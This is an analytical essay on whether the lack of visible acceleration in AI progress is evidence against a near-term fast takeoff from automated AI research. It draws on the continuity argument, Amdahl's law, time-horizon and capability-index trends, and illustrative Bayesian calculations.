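# Missing visible acceleration as evidence about a fast takeoff from automated AI research

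## Automated AI research and the measures of AI progress

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development work that people used to do. The leading AI companies already do this on a large scale. Some researchers expect that once AI systems can do all of this work, each generation will build a better successor, and progress that would have taken years at the pace before automation will take months or less. This speedup is a fast takeoff. The continuity argument gives a reason to doubt that one is close. If fully automated research would make progress explosive, today's partly automated research should already make it somewhat faster, so a fast takeoff soon looks less likely where observers can find no such acceleration. The argument depends heavily on what counts as acceleration, which is not obvious because AI progress was already very fast before AI contributed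 much to it.

### What AI researchers do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn faster from a different mix of training text. She writes the code, prepares two sets of data, trains a small model on each, compares their scores and decides whether the gain is large enough to try the new mix on a bigger model. Changes that keep improving the scores go into the training of the final model. That training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and engineers monitor it in case something breaks.

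Automation of AI research is partial while people still do some of the work, and full when they no longer need to do any. Partial automation ranges from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to teams of AI agents doing most of a project.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is somewhere in the middle of that range. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. When asked to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible, Claude achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People still choose which problems to work on and which results to believe. AI's share is much lower when measured by finished work instead of lines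 of code. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

### Machines that design better machines

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an explosion of intelligence would unquestionably follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the passage and points out that it relies on repetition, with the first machine building a second, the second a third, and so on. Good left open how long each round takes and how much it adds. His premises would allow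 a series of machines that each took a year to build and were only slightly better than the last, without an explosion.

Later versions of the argument require only a machine that does AI research about as well as a good human researcher, because a company can run so many copies of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate how many copies OpenAI could run. The company has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much computing power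 to run as today's systems do, and it leaves out the computing power needed for the researchers' experiments. Still, it shows where the feedback comes from. If the automated researchers find a way to run the same model with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many of them, and the larger workforce can look for the next improvement.

That improvement would be in software, which is only one of the two sources of AI progress. The other is more computing power, from more and better chips. Researchers often multiply the two to get the "effective compute" of a training run. For example, a company with twice the chips and training methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. For the continuity argument, this means that progress can speed up simply because companies spend more on chips, without any help from AI.

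AI could in principle improve hardware too, but slowly. Ord estimates that one turn of the feedback loop takes decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, months for better training methods, and seconds for changes to the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions. He doubts that the very short loops can produce much progress on their own, because a better scaffold doesn't change the model inside it.

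Discussion of a fast takeoff centres on the software intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff that comes from better algorithms, data and training methods without more hardware. It is the quickest route and the least certain. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives odds of about 50% that software improvements alone would keep progress accelerating after full automation. The figure is about 65% for chip design and about 80% for chip production, with robots building the factories. These are judgements by a research group that called its own note rough, and they leave out regulation and other ways people might slow progress.

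### How to measure AI progress

Algorithmic efficiency is the measure closest to software progress. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) that it doubles about every 4.5 months. At that pace, a model that costs $100 million in compute to train today would cost about $16 million a year from now, even if chips got no cheaper. But the measure compares ways of reaching a level that some model has already reached, so it does not easily account for new abilities that no earlier model had.

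The time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial program with custom code for graphics chips took eight hours. The researchers then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve of success against task length and found the length at which the curve crossed 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, that was about 50 minutes.

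A model with a horizon of 50 minutes fails half of the tasks of that length, so it cannot be left alone with any job that long. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long. The horizon also does not measure how long the model works. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For the more recent trend, Chan, Winter and colleagues give a doubling time of about three months since 2024, and Anthropic gives roughly four. Ord warns against reading too much into very long horizons. The measure resembles an engineer's mean time between failures, and even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test.

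Single benchmarks wear out quickly, since a test on which every model scores near 100% can no longer tell them apart. The research group Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using models that have taken several of the tests to work out which tests are harder. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. In the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability C has an expected score of

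1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α is how sharply that benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point has no meaning by itself, but it converts back into test results. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, a model at 140 should score 25%, one at 145 should score 48% and one at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, where α is smaller, the same ten points lift the expected score only from 39% to 59%.

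Steady progress appears as a straight line on the ECI (a fixed number of points a year) but as an exponential curve on the time horizon. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Because the usual rating scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Likewise, each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant, about 1.23 for ARC-AGI. So a straight line on the ECI doesn't show that AI progress is slower than the time horizon suggests, and an exponential time horizon doesn't show that there is a feedback loop. The test for acceleration is whether each measure is rising faster than its own earlier trend.

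### Growth and acceleration

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Here, progress accelerates when the doubling time gets shorter. Both cases in the table start from the 4.5-month doubling time of algorithmic efficiency. In one case it stays constant, and in the other each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan, Winter and colleagues derive this ratio for fully automated research from past returns to research effort, assuming that neither computing power nor data limits progress.

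| Doubling | Efficiency (start = 1) | Constant: length of doubling, months | Constant: total months | Shrinking: length of doubling, months | Shrinking: total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 4 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 3rd | 8 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| 5th | 32 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| 7th | 128 | 4.5 | 31.5 | 0.9 | 16.0 |
| 9th | 512 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 17.2 |

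With a constant doubling time, efficiency grows 512-fold in under three and a half years, much faster than almost any other technology improves. The ninth doubling takes as long as the first, but it adds 256 units of efficiency where the first added 1, so on a chart with a linear scale the curve bends upward and looks like a takeoff. Human researchers with growing budgets produced curves like that for years.

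If each doubling takes less time than the last, the same gain takes about 17 months. By the end, progress is roughly ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original rate takes about five weeks. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on because they reach the second doubling only about a month apart.

Doubling times do sometimes shrink, though rarely. Forethought gives the example of the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. No such trend can continue forever. If the shrinking series in the table continued without end, it would fit infinitely many doublings into less than 19 months, and Ord argues that some minimum time per round of improvement would stop it well before then. He sketches a more likely course, in which progress is exponential while people do the research, its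 growth rate rises as AI takes over more of the work, and it then settles into a much faster exponential until it nears some ceiling. In that case, the acceleration happens during partial automation, so the present is a reasonable time to look for it.

The continuity argument looks for visible acceleration, which is a shortening of doubling times or a steeper capability trend that outside observers can detect in the data. The acceleration need not continue indefinitely, so a doubling time that fell from eight months to four and stayed there would count. So would a steeper trend on the ECI, such as the one Epoch AI found from April 2024 onward. Acceleration alone does not show that AI is doing the research, and Epoch AI notes that this change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

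### Uplift and the progress multiplier

Claims that AI has made research "four times faster" can mean two different things. One is uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise researchers' output on their own work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate of uplift was about four, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Estimates of uplift depend on what is measured. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Kwa (2026), in a note on that figure, points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job, and his models imply an uplift from coding agents of more than two. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents reported working three times as fast at the median, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.

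The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI progress as a whole. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a scenario study, uses the multiplier to convert human-only research time into calendar time. If people alone would need a year to get from one milestone to the next, a multiplier of three cuts that to four months. The multiplier is usually much smaller than uplift. A researcher who writes code four times as fast still waits just as long for the training run to finish, and she may spend the time saved on experiments that were not worth doing when they took a week. Estimates of the difference vary. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough.

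A company's pace relative to its own past also differs from the progress multiplier, which compares its pace with what it would be without AI assistance. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A lab could double its pace by buying many more chips, even if AI assistance gave it no speedup (a multiplier of one).

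## The continuity argument, premise by premise

The continuity argument has five premises and a conclusion. "Soon" here means within the next few years.

1. Full automation of AI research would cause a fast takeoff.
2. The effect of automation on the pace of AI progress grows gradually with the share of the research that AI does.
3. AI already does a substantial share of AI research.
4. Outside observers would be able to see the resulting acceleration.
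5. They see none.
6. Therefore a fast takeoff soon is less likely than it seemed before anyone looked.

Together, the first four premises imply that progress should already be visibly speeding up. If it isn't, at least one of the four is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Sceptics reject the first and conclude that even full automation, at least with the methods and chips of the next few years, would fall short of an explosion. Anyone who still expects a fast takeoff in the near future has to reject one of the other three or dispute the fifth.

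### What each premise assumes

Sceptics take the first premise from their opponents. Chan, Winter and colleagues support it by imagining the reverse case. If there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or they worked a tenth as fast, progress would probably slow dramatically, so a much larger or faster workforce could speed it up a great deal. They estimate that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But adding researchers may not help as much as removing them hurts, because the new ones may all have to wait for the same chips. The objection that computing power limits research therefore challenges this premise. A shortage of computing power would explain why progress has not sped up, but it might also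 hold back fully automated research.

Explosive progress need not be infinite. Ord gives the example of a capability A that grows according to

dA/dt = A log A, with the solution A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Its growth rate keeps rising, but A stays finite at every date. An argument that progress cannot become infinite therefore does not refute the first premise.

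The argument depends mostly on the premise that the effect is gradual. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a mechanism that fits this premise, in which each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research process as AI takes over more tasks. The premise also has some historical support, since large jumps in an established technological trend have been rare, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. But that finding excludes the moment when a measure first rises from zero, and AI's contribution to AI research was close to zero until recently. The premise also doesn't specify the shape of the curve. The effect could grow by the same amount with every extra tenth of the work that AI does, or stay tiny until the last tenth. The threshold objection relies on this ambiguity, because feedback that is slightly too weak to sustain itself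 may look much like no feedback at all.

For the third premise, Chan, Winter and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company". Google reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. But a company can use AI widely without handing work over to it. In March 2026, AI still completed only a tiny share of Anthropic's work with only high-level supervision, so the kind of automation that matters most may be only months old. The objection that AI systems are too weak or too newly adopted applies here.

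Research could also accelerate without outsiders noticing. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. It describes a scenario in which research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company. The fourth premise could therefore fail because of secrecy. The objection about delay and noise gives another reason it could fail, since faster research this spring may not show in benchmark scores until next year.

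The data on the fifth premise are mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on several measures, but not on WeirdML.

### Christiano's run-up

The premise that the effect is gradual owes much to *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that it is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as useful, someone will build it first. He concluded that a slightly less intelligent AI will precede an incredibly intelligent one and will already transform the world. By the same reasoning, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. By the time people drop out of AI research, they will be adding only a little to its output,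 so their departure will not suddenly remove a bottleneck.

Christiano turned the continuity argument into a forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes this forecast. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy has been growing at 3 to 4%, which doubles it in about two decades. Christiano called his scenario a slow takeoff, but he stressed that it means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. He gave odds of about one in three to a fast takeoff, meaning one without a four-year doubling first.

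Christiano described how this would look in AI research in a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that self-improving AI could take off abruptly. Christiano said that at some point AI would make people and AI together twice as productive at AI research. The next doubling of speed might come six months later, and the one after that three months later. AI would overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were, and from that point he expected a takeoff to take something like a year rather than weeks. Christiano used continuity to predict a visible run-up to a takeoff, and today's sceptics treat the absence of that run-up as evidence against a fast takeoff.

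Christiano made one exception that later writers often leave out. He thought an abrupt takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI in research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly started using it. His argument for continuity therefore applies only where people put AI to work about as soon as it becomes useful.

Yudkowsky accepted that every technology has precursors but thought they gave little warning. He noted that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. A reaction dies out if each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions but grows if the average is 1.001, so a tiny, continuous change can produce a completely different outcome. He also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to ours but who have come nowhere near reaching the Moon. Christiano replied that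 evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas AI companies work hard to make each model useful, so usefulness should rise smoothly. Yudkowsky still thought the comparison showed that a small change in design can open up a very wide range of abilities.

Christiano predicted bad coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large effect on the speed of coding well before any takeoff. That is roughly what happened between 2021 and 2026. This supports continuity in what AI can do, but it is much weaker evidence that the pace of progress rises smoothly as AI's share of the research grows, and the continuity argument depends on that second claim.

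The two men also disagreed about time. Yudkowsky was willing to grant that a mediocre self-improver would come first, perhaps a month before a great one. A curve can be continuous and still extremely steep, which *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, illustrates with Mount Everest. The essay describes a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Observers with yearly data could hardly miss a three-year run-up, but they could easily miss one that lasted a month.

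### Who draws the inference now

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gives the clearest recent statement of the sceptical view in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he sees no signs of acceleration, and he calculates that the feedback loop would need to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He concludes that the evidence does not point to a sudden explosion "anytime soon". His case also relies on estimates of how quickly research gets harder. He acknowledges that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the piece, calls himself agnostic and says that Naam's case rests on many assumptions.

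Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the recent past similarly but reach a different conclusion. They call the progress of the last few years rapid but largely steady, and they accept that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion. But they think the newest systems are probably getting close to that level. If so, one would expect steady progress until now whether an explosion is near or far off.

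Toner and colleagues warn against the inference most directly. They found that experts who disagree about AI research automation also hold different assumptions about how AI research works. New data may therefore fail to settle the dispute, and an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or rule out. They still want companies to report more about automation, because they think better data would help even if it left the experts divided.

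Some researchers who take the possibility of a takeoff seriously also rely on continuity. Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, advised AI companies to watch for early warning signs, including accelerating software progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also recommends monitoring for early signs. That advice makes sense only if a takeoff would probably give some warning. Anyone who would treat an acceleration as evidence of a takeoff should therefore treat its absence as at least slight evidence against one.

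There is also testimony that the acceleration has begun. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality and quick release of the company's Gemini 4 models (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google released four versions in five weeks. This is weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can release several variants of one advance, but Kavukcuoglu can see work that outsiders can't.

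### The inference in probabilities

How much reassurance the missing acceleration should give depends on how often a coming takeoff would leave no trace at this stage. Bayes' rule makes the dependence exact. Write T for a fast takeoff soon and N for no visible acceleration now:

P(T | N) = P(N | T) · P(T) / [P(N | T) · P(T) + P(N | not T) · P(not T)]

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose the probability of a fast takeoff soon is 30% before anyone looks at the data. Suppose also that if no takeoff is coming, the chance of seeing no acceleration is 90%. The other 10% covers cases where progress speeds up for some other reason, such as a surge in spending on chips.

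In 1,000 hypothetical worlds like this one, a takeoff is coming in 300, and observers see no acceleration in 630 of the other 700. If a coming takeoff produces no visible acceleration half the time, observers see none in another 150 worlds. A takeoff is then coming in 150 of the 780 worlds without visible acceleration, or about 19%. If a coming takeoff produces no visible acceleration 80% of the time, the share is 240 out of 870, or about 28%.

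| Chance that a coming takeoff leaves no visible trace yet | Probability of a takeoff if observers see no acceleration | Probability of a takeoff if they do see one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 79% |
| 50% | 19% | 68% |
| 80% | 28% | 46% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

Most of the dispute is about which row to use. The replies about weak systems, thresholds and delay are all reasons to choose a lower row, where the missing acceleration hardly matters. But as the last column shows, someone who thinks a coming takeoff would be invisible 90% of the time also has no reason, on these numbers, to worry more if progress does visibly speed up. The reply about computing power can lower the 30% itself, because it bears on whether full automation would be explosive in the first place.

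Some forecasters would start from a lower probability. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. That event is milder than many versions of a fast takeoff, since it only triples the pace of progress. If a coming takeoff would show no early acceleration half the time, the missing acceleration lowers the 8% to about 5%.

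The calculation also assumes that observers know the acceleration is missing. Under the 50% assumption, 780 of the 1,000 worlds were calm, so anyone who accepts those numbers should have been 78% confident of seeing calm. If the data leave that person only 60% sure that there is no acceleration, the data are more worrying than expected. Weighting the two results in the table by 60% and 40% gives a probability of about 39%, above the original 30%. Mixed data can therefore be evidence for a fast takeoff, rather than weaker evidence against it.

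### Three conclusions that people draw

People use the missing acceleration to support three different conclusions: that a fast takeoff will never happen, that it won't happen soon, and that a takeoff will be slower when it comes. The next table splits the 30% from the earlier example between takeoffs with long and short run-ups, and the remaining 70% between a later takeoff and none. These numbers are also illustrative.

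| Possibility | Probability before looking | Chance of seeing no acceleration now | Probability after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff soon, after a long run-up | 15% | 20% | 4% |
| Fast takeoff soon, after a short run-up | 15% | 80% | 15% |
| Fast takeoff later | 30% | 90% | 35% |
| No fast takeoff ever | 40% | 90% | 46% |

Missing visible acceleration mainly lowers the probability of a takeoff soon, from 30% to 19%. The probability of a takeoff at any time falls less, from 60% to 54%, because someone who expects a takeoff in 2045 also expects to see nothing unusual today.

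Writers who conclude that a takeoff will never happen rely on other arguments. The essay *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* puts the probability of runaway self-improvement far below 0.01% because every research field in history has run into diminishing returns. That is much too confident, since even a thousand fields without an exception would leave a probability of about 0.1% that the next one is an exception under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Progress can also speed up despite diminishing returns if the research workforce grows fast enough. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), argues more carefully that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support. If he is right, there is little reason to expect a takeoff, but the assumptions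 could still be true.

If a takeoff is coming soon despite the lack of visible acceleration, it will probably be abrupt. The idea that it will be slower is the easiest of the three to get wrong. A slow takeoff of the kind Christiano described begins with a long run-up, which should have been visible by now. In the table, long and short run-ups start out equally likely, but once observers see no acceleration, a short run-up is four times as likely as a long one.

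The missing acceleration could support a slower takeoff if it showed that automation adds little to progress even when AI does much of the research. Full automation might then also speed up progress less than expected. This argument, which is close to Naam's, requires both a flat trend and an estimate of how much acceleration the present amount of automation should have caused.

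## How much acceleration partial automation should cause

To treat a flat trend as evidence, we need to know how much faster AI progress should already be. That depends on how much more research people get done with AI's help and how much that extra research speeds up AI progress. The effect shrinks at both steps. At today's level of automation, most reasonable assumptions give an acceleration of between a few per cent and 20%.

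### Amdahl's law

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it in the 1960s to computers with many processors. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose coding takes up 40% of AI researchers' time and AI makes it five times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 68, with 8 hours for coding and 60 for everything else, so research labour becomes 1.47 times as productive.

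Speeding up the coding further hardly helps. At ten times the original coding speed, the project takes 64 hours. With instant coding it still takes 60, which is only 1.67 times faster than the original 100 hours. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − f). To make researchers four times as productive, AI has to speed up at least 75% of their work. To make them 50 times as productive, it has to speed up at least 98%, which is close to full automation.

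Amdahl's law is most useful while people still do some of the work, but critics have also used it to argue against very fast progress after full automation. A contributor to the online discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* argues that if AI gives little help with activities that make up 1% of the work, progress can become at most 100 times faster. That would still be a fast takeoff. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applied the law to the AI 2027 scenario, but the critic later agreed that this rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the scenario's milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" in that scenario must match the best people at every part of the job, so by definition no slow human task remains.

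### From research labour to a doubling time

The second step needs five assumptions:

1. Software progress rises with research labour to the power of 0.4 if the computing power for experiments stays the same. Doubling the labour then makes software progress 32% faster.
2. Better algorithms triple the efficiency of training each year, while training compute grows 4.5-fold. Algorithms therefore supply ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4.5), or 42%, of the growth in effective compute.
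3. AI assistance speeds up the algorithms but not the growth in training compute.
4. Without AI assistance the time horizon would double every seven months, and it doubles faster in proportion to the growth rate of effective compute.
5. Improvements don't get harder to find when research speeds up, and they show up in the data at once.

With a labour gain of 1.47, software progress becomes 1.47^0.4 = 1.17 times as fast. Since software accounts for 42% of total progress, total progress becomes 0.42 × 1.17 + 0.58 = 1.07 times as fast. This shortens the doubling time from seven months to about 6.5 months.

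| Gain in research labour | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress | Doubling time, months | Growth of the time horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.0 | 3.3-fold |
| 1.47 | 1.17 | 1.07 | 6.5 | 3.6-fold |
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.31 | 5.3 | 4.8-fold |
| 50 | 4.78 | 2.60 | 2.7 | 22-fold |

Nobody could detect the change in doubling time from 7 to 6.5 months with today's data, because published estimates for the same recent period range from about three months to about four. A fourfold labour gain would be easier to see, but it would take time. After two years, the time horizon would have grown about 23-fold instead of 11-fold. Only the 50-fold gain would be obvious within months. The doubling time would shrink by the same proportions from any starting point, so a four-month doubling time would fall to 3.7, 3.0 and 1.5 months in the three cases.

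In the last row, AI speeds up 98% or more of the work, but a year of progress would still take nearly five months. That is a big change, but it doesn't compress years into months. On these assumptions, a fast takeoff requires something beyond a simple gain in labour, such as compounding feedback or AI that chooses much better experiments than people do.

### How much the assumptions matter

The exponent of 0.4 is not well measured. Redwood Research prefers 0.55 and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses lower values, which work out to roughly 0.1 to 0.35.

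Another estimate comes from the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, for which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they could work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. People who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of their own time, so they would make progress about seven times as fast (30 × 0.22). This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.55. The match with Redwood's figure is weak evidence, because the estimate rests on six answers and a guess about how to adjust them. There is also a large, separate dispute about whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power.

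Estimates of the algorithmic share vary too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. For pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, one estimate is threefold a year, and another is 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. For the whole training process, estimates are 3.5-fold and tenfold. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the algorithmic share ranges from 21% with the lowest of these figures to 60% with the highest. Redwood puts the share at about two thirds. The estimates vary partly because companies have published little about how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, so outsiders can't cleanly separate the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger training runs.

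The next table shows what happens to a seven-month doubling time under different combinations.

| Exponent on labour | Algorithmic share | Labour gain of 1.47 | Labour gain of 4 | Labour gain of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38% | 6.8 months | 6.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 0.4 | 42% | 6.5 months | 5.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 0.4 | 60% | 6.4 months | 4.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 0.55 | 67% | 6.0 months | 4.0 months | 1.2 months |
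| 0.7 | 67% | 5.8 months | 3.3 months | 0.7 months |

The most and least favourable assumptions differ by only a month when the labour gain is 1.47, but by a factor of seven when it is 50. People who disagree completely about full automation therefore make nearly the same prediction for modest partial automation, and a flat trend at that level can't show which of them is right.

The same arithmetic helps explain why Anthropic and Redwood disagree about the labour gain needed to double overall progress. Anthropic's estimate is about 40-fold, if the uplift it observed is the fourfold one from its staff survey, and Redwood's is 5.3-fold. An exponent of 0.4 and an algorithmic share of 42% give 21-fold. Getting Anthropic's figure would take an exponent of about 0.33 with that share, or about 0.25 with Redwood's share. Anthropic may therefore think that computing power matters more to its research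 than Redwood thinks it does, but the company has not published the model behind its estimate.

The fifth assumption probably makes the predicted acceleration too large. If improvements get harder to find, the speedup from a one-time rise in productivity fades over time. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027), corrects an earlier model that overlooked this. In that model, AI that doubled the pace of software research would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency.

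Past gains in researchers' productivity do seem to have faded in this way. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) repeats a researcher's remark that some tasks that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code libraries. Yet progress stayed roughly constant over that decade. This is only an anecdote, but research companies have also been adding staff and chips very quickly without a matching acceleration. Kwa calculates that the yearly tripling of computing power alone multiplies research input by about 1.6. With the same exponents, making labour 1.47 times as productive adds only as much research input as five months of that growth in computing power.

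### Why the share of AI-written code is misleading

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% AI-written code can't be used directly as f in Amdahl's law, because f is a share of all the work and coding is only part of it. Suppose again that coding is 40% of the work. If AI writes 80% of the code and this takes people no time, they still have a fifth of the coding to do. Coding is then five times faster, and the gain in research labour is 1.47, as in the first example. Setting f at 0.8 would instead imply that researchers could become up to five times as productive.

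Even that is generous, because people spend time telling the AI what to write and checking the result, and the fifth of the code they still write themselves is probably the hardest. The average share of code written by AI can also be lower than the headline figure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of the company's teams, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true of a minority of teams and that the company-wide average was more like 50%.

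Lines of code are also a poor measure of productivity. In a trial by METR in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa reports that METR staff have had AI build a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo a project's entire statistical analysis as a single check. Such code has some value, but much less per line than the code people would have written anyway. Anthropic says that its eightfold rise in lines per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

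As coding gets faster, the remaining tasks take up a larger share of the work. In the example, coding falls from 40 hours out of 100 to 8 out of 68, or 12% of the work. Doubling coding speed again would make researchers only 6% more productive. Further gains have to come from AI that helps choose experiments and interpret results. These tasks are harder to automate because it is harder to check whether the AI did them well.

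However, Amdahl's law is too pessimistic in assuming that the mix of tasks stays fixed, because researchers can switch to projects that need a lot of code. Kwa shows that Anthropic's staff must have done something like this. If coding was half of their work and the mix had stayed fixed, their code output could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. Even if the AI's code is 2.6 times as long as it needs to be, output still rose about threefold, which is above that limit.

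Kwa therefore uses a formula from economics in which researchers can partly substitute one kind of work for another. If coding is half the work, the labour gain is the square root of the rise in code output, or a factor of about 2.8. He lowers this to about 2.5, mainly because AI probably helps most with the least important code. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 5.9 months. His estimate assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but he admits that some may be writing more code because it has become more fun.

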